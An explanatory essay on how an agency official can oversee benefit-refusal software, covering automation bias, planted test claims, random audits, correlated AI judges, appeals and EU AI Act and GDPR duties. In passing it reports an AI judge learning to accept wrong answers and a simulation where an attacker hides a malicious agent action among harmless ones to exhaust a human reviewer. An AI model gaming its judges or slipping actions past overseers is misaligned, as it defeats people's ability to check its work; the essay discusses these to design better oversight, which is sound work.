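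It does show how much the official's earlier calculation depends on her investigators. If they corrected only 39% of the wrongful refusals that the auditor disputed, and never overturned a proper one, investigating every disputed refusal would cost 165 instead of 67. Reversing them all would cost less, at 135. Investigation would be the better policy only if the investigators corrected at least 58%. They might well do so, because they know from the auditor's objection that something may be wrong, whereas the programmers had no such warning about a silent defect.

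### Information that the system lacked

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at spotting bad advice. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that used administrative records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool labelled the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

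A fault in the tool then made it miscalculate some of its inputs, often by recording zero where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 referrals in which the workers had a choice.

The hotline workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families also opened a case more often when the displayed score had been too low. This suggests that the hotline workers had recognised real risks and weren't just distrusting the tool.

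They had not ignored the tool either. After the county introduced it, they investigated 71% of genuinely high-scoring cases, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

This was a study of past records, not an experiment, and it judged decisions against the recalculated score, which could itself misjudge a family. The 57% also means that workers still investigated most of the cases that the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. But their behaviour is hard to explain by chance. Unlike most participants in the experiments, they heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the correct records.

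| People checking | What they had beyond the system's inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers predicting risk before trial | Race and gender | Less accurate than the score |
| Professionals choosing applicants | Nothing with the generic AI; gender and nationality with the fair AI | Earned no more than without AI |
| Freelancers checking GPT-4's answers | Online sources, if they found the right ones | No better than accepting every answer |
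| Child-welfare workers | The call and the correct records | Followed wrong scores less often |

The same explanation fits some earlier, more encouraging results. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a language model did better than unaided people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

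Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

Extra information is not enough by itself. The freelancers had the internet, but they had to find the relevant facts themselves, and they looked for them after reading a confident answer. The child-welfare workers received the relevant information as part of their job. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that staff hired later might not do as well. The study can't separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the information.

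This gives the agency another reason to check disputed refusals with claimants and employers as well as against the file. HMRC's check of employment records helped in the same way, by adding information that the flight data did not contain.

### Records that reveal each error

The agency's overall reversal rate can't show which error its caseworkers are making. A low rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody questions it. The official needs separate records for automation bias, unwarranted reversal and selective adherence.

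**Responses to planted errors** reveal automation bias. The official could add fictitious claims to the caseworkers' normal work, including some proper claims that the software appears to have flagged. If caseworkers refuse 60% of these, some refusals may be due to difficult files rather than the flag. She should give the same files to other caseworkers without a flag. If they refuse 20%, the flag accounts for the other 40 percentage points. The study of silent defects had no such comparison, so it measured how often people missed errors but not how many they would have avoided on their own.

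She also has to space out the planted errors. In the programming study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a batch of obvious errors could make caseworkers more alert for the afternoon, and the test would then overstate how well they usually work. As in the test of an AI checker, some of the planted flags should be correct.

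**The accuracy of reversals** shows what share of them were unwarranted. Suppose two caseworkers each reverse 60 out of 1,000 refusals, and reviewers find that 30 of the first caseworker's reversals were right but only six of the second's. If 5% of refusals are wrongful, picking 60 at random would get about three right, so the second caseworker is only a little better than chance. At the costs used earlier, reversals do more good than harm if more than 20% of them are right. On balance, the first caseworker's reversals save the agency and its claimants 90, while the second's cost them 30.

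**Reversal rates by group** can reveal selective adherence, but only alongside the error rates for each group. Suppose the caseworkers made these reversals in the earlier example of two groups with 200 refusals each:

| Group | Wrongful refusals reversed | Proper refusals reversed | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 2 of 190 | 5% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 5% |

The caseworkers reversed decisions at the same rate in both groups, yet they corrected 80% of the errors in group A and only 40% in group B. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing decisions to override an AI for bias. But as with complaints, the official also needs a random sample of the cases that nobody raised, because a review of overrides would miss the 12 wrongful refusals that the caseworkers left in place in group B.

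Even then, the gap might exist because group B's files contain less evidence. To find out, she can plant pairs of files that are identical except for details that indicate the claimant's group, and give each version to different caseworkers. If they reverse the refusal more often for group A, a difference in evidence can't be the reason.

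## Random audits, second observers and appeals

Planted files show how caseworkers handle errors the official already knows about. To estimate how many real errors everyone has missed, she needs reviewers to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody disputed. These checks also discourage observers from hiding faults, because a reviewer might find them.

### Estimating the errors that nobody flagged

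Suppose an auditor reads 1,200 refusals and flags 200 as wrongful. Reviewers examine all 200 and agree that 60 were wrongful. They also pick 50 of the 1,000 unflagged refusals at random and find that four were wrongful. That rate of 8% implies about 80 wrongful refusals among the 1,000, so the auditor probably missed more errors than the 60 he found.

The reviewers examined one in 20 of the unflagged refusals, so each one they examined stands for 20. The estimated total is therefore 60 + 4 × 20 = 140 wrongful refusals, or 12% of the 1,200. Without this weighting, the official might use the wrongful share of the examined refusals, which is 64 out of 250, or 26%. That is too high because the reviewers examined every flagged case. Counting all the unexamined refusals as correct would give 64 out of 1,200, or 5%, which is too low.

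The estimate of 80 has a large standard error:

1,000 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 50) ≈ 38

A 95% interval runs from about 30 to 190 wrongful refusals, or 3% to 19%. At the costs used earlier for disputed refusals, an investigation is worthwhile if a refusal has more than a 5% chance of being wrongful. The estimate of 8% suggests that the official should investigate all the unflagged refusals, but she can't be sure because the interval includes rates below 5%. If the reviewers examined 200 refusals and found 16 errors, the standard error would fall to 19 and the interval would start at about 5%.

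### Deterring an observer from hiding faults

Now suppose the manager of the complaints unit gains 1 by hiding a fault if nobody finds out, and loses 9 if reviewers expose it. If they examine each unflagged case with probability q, hiding a fault is worth

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 = 1 − 10q

This reaches zero when q is 10%, so a manager who weighs only these gains and losses reports honestly when q is 10% or higher. In general, the chance of review has to be at least gain / (gain + loss).

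The sample of 50 gave each unflagged refusal a 5% chance of review, which was enough for a rough estimate but too little to deter him. To deter him, the official could have 100 cases reviewed or raise his loss to 19. If the reviewers recognise only half of the hidden faults they examine, she needs to have 20% of cases reviewed. Estimation depends mainly on the number of reviews, but deterrence depends on the share of cases reviewed, so a large agency needs many more reviews to deter than to measure its error rate.

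*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes training AI systems with a protocol that uses random review for both purposes. A solver answers questions, an auditor screens the answers using few resources, and a judge takes more resources to consult. In the benefits agency, the software would be the solver, the observer would be the auditor, and the reviewers would be the judge.

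1. The solver submits an answer or declines to give one.
2. The auditor flags the answer as wrong or lets it pass.
3. The judge reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the unflagged ones. The draw takes place after the auditor has decided, and neither the solver nor the auditor can see it.
4. The rewards depend on the flag and the judge's verdict. If random review exposes an error that the auditor missed, both the solver and the auditor can lose by it, so the auditor doesn't profit simply from staying silent.

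Answers the judge never saw do not count as correct in the training data. Estimates of overall quality use the same kind of weighting as the 20 above.

Random review guarantees only that every error has some chance of exposure. Suppose the auditor flags 30% of all wrong answers and 10% of all right ones. To deter wrong answers, the penalty must be more than five times what the solver gains from one, because giving a right answer lowers the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points. If the auditor flagged right answers more often than wrong ones, the penalties could encourage wrong answers.

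The protocol is still a proposal. The paper's experiments instead tested repeatedly adjusting the rewards during training. In a single training run, a small coding model's rate of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while the rate stayed near 60% in each of three comparison runs. The model also gave fewer wrong answers on a separate set of problems, partly because it declined to answer much more often.

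### Penalties and audit rates

In a simpler version of the model, the auditor isn't bound to any audit rate and audits only when it expects to gain. Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour when

audit rate = gain from misbehaving / penalty

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The penalty affects the audit rate but not how often the solver is honest. If the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 10 when caught, the audit rate is 10%. Doubling the penalty halves that rate to 5%. If the auditor gains 5 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing extra for a false alarm, 80% of answers are honest under either penalty. Raising the reward for a catch to 10 would increase that to 90%.

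If a heavier penalty made every answer honest, auditors would find nothing and have no reason to keep looking. Audits would then stop, and misbehaving would be worthwhile again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues add that the balance between auditing and misbehaving is generally unstable, so the two sides may never settle there.

The result changes if the auditor commits to its audit rates in advance. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model an agency whose claimants may misreport their circumstances, with a US benefit that has a $2,000 limit on assets as an example. The agency announces how often it will audit each type of claim. Heavier penalties and cheaper audits then never leave the agency worse off, because it can't respond to good behaviour by auditing less. The audit rate for each type of claim is

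(payment − most that a false claim may be worth) / penalty

With a penalty of 400 and a limit of 50 on what a false claim may be worth, the agency would audit 37.5% of claims for 200 and 12.5% of claims for 100, which makes all false claims equally unattractive. The official can apply the lesson to her observers by fixing the share of reports she will check and protecting the budget for checks even in years when they find nothing.

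Das and colleagues assume that an audit never penalises an honest claimant. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, drop that assumption. To deter cheating in their model, the chance of detection multiplied by the applicant's loss if caught must at least equal the gain from cheating. For example, an applicant can qualify for a loan by earning a credential at a cost of 0.6 or by inflating a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2. Cheating saves 0.4, and the applicant would lose 2 if caught, so checking 20% of asset statements is enough. Checking more would not deter any more applicants like this one, and it would lead to more false accusations.

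They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones. An agency that keeps no record of the people it wrongly accuses is in the same position as the firm.

### What a second observer adds

The official could also ask other observers about the same criterion, such as a welfare charity or an ombudsman. Suppose that each one's report on refusals avoided has the same noise variance and bias variance as the complaints unit's, both 1.0. If she averages n observers whose biases have a correlation of c, the discount becomes

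k = V / (V + N / n + B × (1 + (n − 1) × c) / n)

The table gives the resulting working weights, which can't exceed the value weight of 0.40.

| Reports averaged | Different observers, independent biases | Different observers, biases correlated at 0.5 | Same observer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

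One report from each of two independent observers is as useful as an unlimited number of reports from one observer. But if the charity and the ombudsman hear mostly from the same confident claimants who complain to the unit, their biases will be similar. If the observers' biases have a correlation of 0.5, the official reaches only 0.27, even with an unlimited number of observers.

AI judges often have this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The paper uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel:

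n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

At that correlation, a panel of any size could be worth at most 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. On one set of questions, the best single judge was right 84% of the time and the majority vote 78%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the weights.

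*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. Such errors can also distort statistical tests. The researchers found a significant difference in 79% of their test panels when they counted every judge's vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair of answers once.

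### Audits that share the first observer's bias

A second observer often checks what the first one reported, but the check is weaker if they share a bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how much weaker in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They study claims that AI systems can improve themselves, but the arithmetic applies to any audit. If an audit shares a fraction λ of the first judge's bias, and its other errors average zero, exactly that fraction of the error in the reported improvement remains in the audit's result.

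For example, the vendor might rewrite its refusal letters so that fewer people complain. If the true score for refusals avoided rises by 0.4 and the unit's bias rises by 0.6, the unit reports an improvement of 1.0. On average, an audit finds an improvement of 0.4 if it shares none of the bias, 0.7 if it shares half, and 1.0 if it shares all of it, which looks like perfect confirmation. If two observers' biases have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second observer shares half of the first's bias on average.

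Auditing on new cases removes the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest of several scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that the auditor shares with the first judge. If the vendor tests 99 new versions of the software, none of them better than the old one, the highest-scoring one will still look better by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. An auditor without the first judge's bias would find no improvement, on average, on new cases.

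The official can measure λ only with a reference whose errors are unrelated to that bias, which is another reason for her reviewers to go back to claimants and employers. A second AI judge from another company may not be such a reference. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI judge learned to accept wrong answers, and judges from other model families accepted them too.

### Spending a limited review budget

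Reviewers have limited time, so the official has to decide which cases they should examine. To estimate error rates for several types of case, she should make the number of reviews of each type proportional to

√(importance × unexplained variance / cost of a review)

The unexplained variance is how much the reviewers' verdicts vary around what she predicts from the observer's reports. If two types of refusal matter equally and cost the same to review, but the second has four times the unexplained variance, she should send twice as many of the second type to review. Splitting 300 reviews into 100 and 200 gives a total squared error 10% lower than an even split.

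She won't know the unexplained variances at the start. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that estimates them as the reviews come in. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human judgements. On a real survey of 68 questions, where an AI system predicted people's answers, it saved at most 4.5% of the judgements. The method helps most when importance, cost and difficulty all vary widely, so an agency with a few similar types of refusal may gain too little to justify the effort.

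The size of each group also matters when the official wants one overall figure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large test from 200 human-checked answers, drawn from groups sorted by the model's confidence. Sampling equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.5, and the theoretically best allocation reduced it to 2.4. A plain random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8, so sampling equal numbers was worse than not grouping the answers at all.

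If the aim is to correct errors, reviewers should look where errors are most likely. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions that scored highest on a measure of bias found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%.

Targeted review misses some errors. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which 20% of an AI system's outputs people should check. Choosing by the model's raw confidence left 36% of the outputs that needed correction unreviewed, compared with 29% when choosing by a separate estimate of whether the model knew the answer. An official who relied only on targeted review would never find those errors, so she should reserve part of the budget for checking a random sample of the remaining outputs. If reviewers examine a random half of the high-risk cases and a random one in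 20 of the others, she can estimate the total number of errors by counting each error found in the first group as two and each in the second as 20.

Sending reviewers more cases can also make them less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or blocks the actions of an AI agent. The reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further action, until reliability reached a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Checking only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced this to 42%, even though some dangerous actions then went unchecked.

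Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the official can't use the simulation to work out how many files a real reviewer can handle. In the simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the reviewer had to check 88% of the harmless actions. When the reviewer had to check only 26% of them, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100. A complaints manager who wanted to protect the vendor could similarly hide serious cases among trivial ones. The official can limit each reviewer's daily caseload, and plant known errors early and late in the day to find out where the limit should be.

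### Appeals as a separate source of reports

Claimants decide which refusals to appeal, so neither the vendor nor the complaints manager controls which cases are reviewed. Claimants may also bring evidence that the software never had. Unlike a complaint, a successful appeal includes a ruling that the refusal should be overturned.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper on content moderation, shows that successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. Each successful appeal is a known error, so the total can't be smaller than the number of successful appeals. This minimum holds even if few people appeal, though it may then be far below the true number. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of how often decisions are wrong, because people who appeal aren't typical.

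In one illustration, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes. The miss would be apparent before all the appeals were decided, because the count of reversals can only rise and would pass 3% of removals once 64% of the successful appeals had come in. If the platform had reversed only 20,000 removals, the count would not show whether it had met the target, since the true error rate could be 2% or 20%.

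The argument holds only if each reversal concerns one of the decisions in the total and the appeal applies the same standard to the same evidence. The first condition fails if the agency compares this year's reversals with this year's refusals and some of those reversals concern refusals from last year. Many benefit appeals would fail the second because the claimant sends in a missing payslip. The official should leave those reversals out if she wants to know whether caseworkers judged the files correctly, but include them if she wants to count valid claims that the agency refused, because the claimants were entitled to the money all along.

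Each group's count of successful appeals is a valid minimum for that group, but comparing groups is riskier. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property-tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, and found that both the number of appeals and the reductions owners won rose steeply with property value. Someone who judged the assessments only by successful appeals could conclude that they treated wealthy owners worst, much as the complaints figures made group A look worse off than group B.

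Like complaints, appeals miss errors in the claimant's favour. Tip-offs from the public can reveal some of these errors. If staff confirm that the agency paid an improper claim it should have refused on the evidence it had, that payment is a known false negative. The number of confirmed cases is likewise a minimum for the total number of false negatives.

Appeals can also provide a check on auditors. Suppose a random audit concludes that at most 2% of refusals were wrongful, but appeals have already overturned 4% of refusals on the original evidence. The audit's sample or standard is probably at fault. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison also cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which randomly selected 5% to 10% of draft decisions for internal quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often higher courts sent cases back. Selecting cases at random does little good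 if reviewers don't recognise the faults that a court would.

Even a court can't reveal an error that it shares with the agency, such as a misreading of the same rule.

### Choosing between the checks

| Check | Main cost | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of unflagged cases | Reviewers' time, mostly spent on correct decisions | Errors that nobody reported, including faults an observer hid | Rare errors in a small sample, and mistakes the reviewers share |
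| Targeted review | Reviewers' time, but less for each error found | Errors that the ranking recognises | Errors in cases that look safe |
| Second observer | Another office or contract | Noise, and bias that only the first observer has | Bias that both observers have |
| Appeals | Hearings, and claimants' time and worry | Wrongful refusals that claimants can prove | Refusals that nobody appeals, and improper payments |

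Appeals are the easiest place to start, because the agency has to hear them anyway and already holds the records. Appeals can prove only that the software is doing badly, so the official also needs a random sample of decisions to tell whether it's doing well.

Whether to add a second observer depends on what else the money could buy. In the running example, measuring the complaints unit's bias on 100 reference cases raises the working weight on a single return from 0.13 to 0.20, and adding one fully independent observer has the same effect. The reference cases are usually the better use of the money, because the reviewers may also find refusals that the agency can correct, and because fully independent observers are hard to find. The second observer is worth more if the manager can change his bias once he knows that the official has measured it.

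## Legal duties and organisational checks

The law prescribes some of an agency's checks, so the agency can't choose them all on cost alone. In Europe the main sources are the AI Act, whose approach comes from product-safety law, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over decisions made with their data. Both focus more on the person who handles individual decisions, such as the caseworker, than on the reports that reach someone like the official.

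### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products and the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, among them education, credit scoring and public services such as benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The official in the example already has these powers.

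Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, although people can also distrust a system that is more accurate than they are. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to decisions left to machines. If so, the vendor has a reason to design software that encourages staff to disagree with it, but the agency and the claimants bear the consequences when staff are wrong to disagree.

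None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

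Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so the exception covers some of the settings where a false match does the most damage. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the exception in full.

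The second reviewer adds less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm 4% of false matches, but if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, both will confirm 12%. Their mistakes could be correlated because they look at the same blurred photograph, or because the second reviewer knows the first one's answer. Having them decide without seeing each other's answers removes only the second cause. The rule also misses more true matches than a single reviewer would. If each reviewer independently confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%.

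### Who has to make the reports reliable

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider (the developer in the example) and the deployer (the agency). The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must document its expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

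The Act places the duty to make people aware of automation bias only on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this doesn't match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the caseworker's screen and the instructions, but the agency deploying the system controls workload, training and time. A provider could put a warning in the manual and claim to have done its part, while the agency gives caseworkers two minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that work, and that the deployer's duty to provide training and support should be read to cover automation bias. That reading is plausible, but the Act doesn't state it explicitly.

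A Polish system shows how much human oversight depends on the organisation deploying the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Advisers were supposed to correct the program and had the authority to override it, but they also had heavy workloads, little training and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides, all obstacles that a better screen would not have removed.

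The Act leaves a similar gap around the official's quarterly returns. The provider's documents give the software's expected accuracy, not its performance in use, which the returns describe. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, and may use data from deployers. If the agency sends the provider the complaints unit's figures, the provider's monitoring will have the same bias as the official's. The Act doesn't specifically require the agency or the provider to re-examine a random sample of decisions. The agency should do this, because it holds the files and the provider has a stake in the result.

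Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because a caseworker could have made the same mistake without the software. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and records. If the log shows a caseworker confirmed 60 refusals in half an hour, an expert could conclude that he wasn't paying attention, but not that any particular refusal was wrong. An agency that already plants test claims, with and without a flag, would have better evidence.

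Someone also has to decide what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. With so few applicants, the difference could easily be due to chance. The overseer may also judge the process fair for other reasons, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's threshold.

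The Act exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and no authority checks the decision before the system goes on sale, so the regulator relies on a report from the party that gains most from the exemption. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a system meant only to support people may still sway them through automation bias.

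### When a human decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that the law authorises. An agency might assume that the article doesn't apply to it because a caseworker signs every refusal.

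The EU's Court of Justice made that assumption risky in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, gave banks credit scores for their customers, and bank staff formally decided whether to lend. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) explains that the court treated the score as an automated decision because staff relied on it so consistently. Laux and Ruschemeier describe the test as whether the final decision depended decisively on the score, even if a person had real power to depart from it. An agency could therefore satisfy the AI Act by warning and training its caseworkers and still make automated decisions under the GDPR.

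Courts and regulators might look at how often staff disagree with a system, but like the agency's reversal rate, this figure doesn't show whether staff disagree in the right cases. EDPS cites an audit which found that police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. A rule that required more disagreement could lead to worse decisions even if oversight appeared to improve.

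In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

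This ruling can improve the information that reaches an overseer. A claimant who learns that the software counted wages from a job she had left can send in proof of the date she left, which gives the official a fact to check instead of a general grievance. The people who ask for explanations will still be a self-selected group, though, and probably much the same people who complain.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) propose a duty to disclose even when no one asks. They argue that organisations may keep their systems secret to hide poor performance, while claiming to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the rules. Large differences between groups, or a system that makes one kind of error much more often than the other, would create a presumption in favour of disclosure. The organisation could then try to justify the pattern.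 Error rates can serve as the trigger because publishing them gives claimants and competitors little to exploit.

If the agency refuses 10% of proper claims and pays 1% of improper ones, it may care more about savings than about claimants, or proper claims may be harder to recognise. The proposal would require the agency to explain which. The error rates must come from a random sample, because rates calculated from complaints would make group A look worse off than group B, and the disclosure duty might then protect the wrong people.

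Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which decisions about disability benefits would normally involve. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

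A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review" by people who have the power to override the system. Neither an override power nor a right to request review shows whether reviewers catch mistakes, and a right to request review does little for claimants who don't know they have it.

### Green's case against relying on human review

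Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of them. His first objection is that in most research, people fail at the tasks these policies give them, for much the same reasons as in the experiments on automation bias.

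Green also objects that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and relied on judges' discretion to contain them. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have passed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's reassurance no longer holds.

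Oversight policies can also shift blame from the people who supply or choose a system to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. Their chief later blamed the investigation rather than the software, although he had put the software's error rate at 96%. The detective could have checked the match more carefully, but police leaders and the vendors had chosen to deploy the system. At the benefits agency, a rule that makes the caseworker responsible for every refusal could likewise protect the vendor and the managers who bought the software.

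Green has stronger evidence for the first objection than for the second. The experiments measure how often people miss errors, while the evidence that oversight policies legitimise bad systems consists of court rulings and public statements. These show officials using human review to defend a system, but not how many agencies would have abandoned their systems without that defence.

### Justification first, then public review

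In the first stage of Green's alternative, an agency would have to justify in writing, before adopting an algorithm, why it is suitable for the decision and why any human oversight would work. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, whether the agency could use the algorithm would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, open tests.

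| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or wholly automated | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or wholly human, with the algorithm only where research shows it helps | Wholly human |

One benefit claim can involve both kinds of decision. Checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit needs little discretion if the records are right, but deciding whether they had a good reason for missing an appointment needs much more. The agency might therefore be able to justify its software for the first task but not the second.

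If an agency plans to have people work with an algorithm, Green wants the two tested together first. The tests would start with experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then move to the staff who would use the algorithm at work. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the tests suggested that it improved people's decisions and that people could oversee it as planned. Monitoring would continue after adoption, including checks for racial differences in how staff override the algorithm.

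In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on surveillance technology, discuss it at an open meeting, and then get the council's approval for the technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as US agencies already do when they make regulations.

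The first stage gives overseers test results that might not otherwise exist. The second stage mainly makes agency leaders answerable by having them defend their decision in public, although comments from claimants or outside experts may also bring in new facts.

Reports could still be biased under this scheme. A council would depend on a document written by the department that wants the software, much as the official depends on a complaints manager with a stake in her decision. An independent body should therefore run the tests, or at least be able to repeat them. Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the algorithm. If existing human decisions are worse than the algorithm's, delaying its use also harms claimants, so the agency should test caseworkers without the software by the same standard.

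### Why keep a reviewer for individual decisions

The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. It warns that an agency shouldn't use human review to excuse a defective system or blame staff for failures they couldn't prevent. But it defends real-time review as the last chance to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. An audit comes later and gives no remedy to people whose cases nobody selects for audit.

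Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrongful. If caseworkers catch 40% of these errors before the refusals take effect, 20 claimants keep their money. A random audit of 100 refusals would find only about five errors, after those claimants had already gone without. But the official can use the audit to estimate the total number of wrongful refusals, whereas she can't learn anything about the 30 remaining errors from the 20 corrections. She therefore needs caseworkers to protect claimants and an audit to measure how well they do it.

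Gaube and colleagues divide these jobs among layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, people in the systemic layer look for patterns and redesign the system, and people in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. In the benefits agency, the caseworker works in the real-time layer and the official mostly in the systemic layer. A caseworker who can't see that the software treats two groups differently hasn't necessarily failed at his job, because the pattern appears only across many cases.

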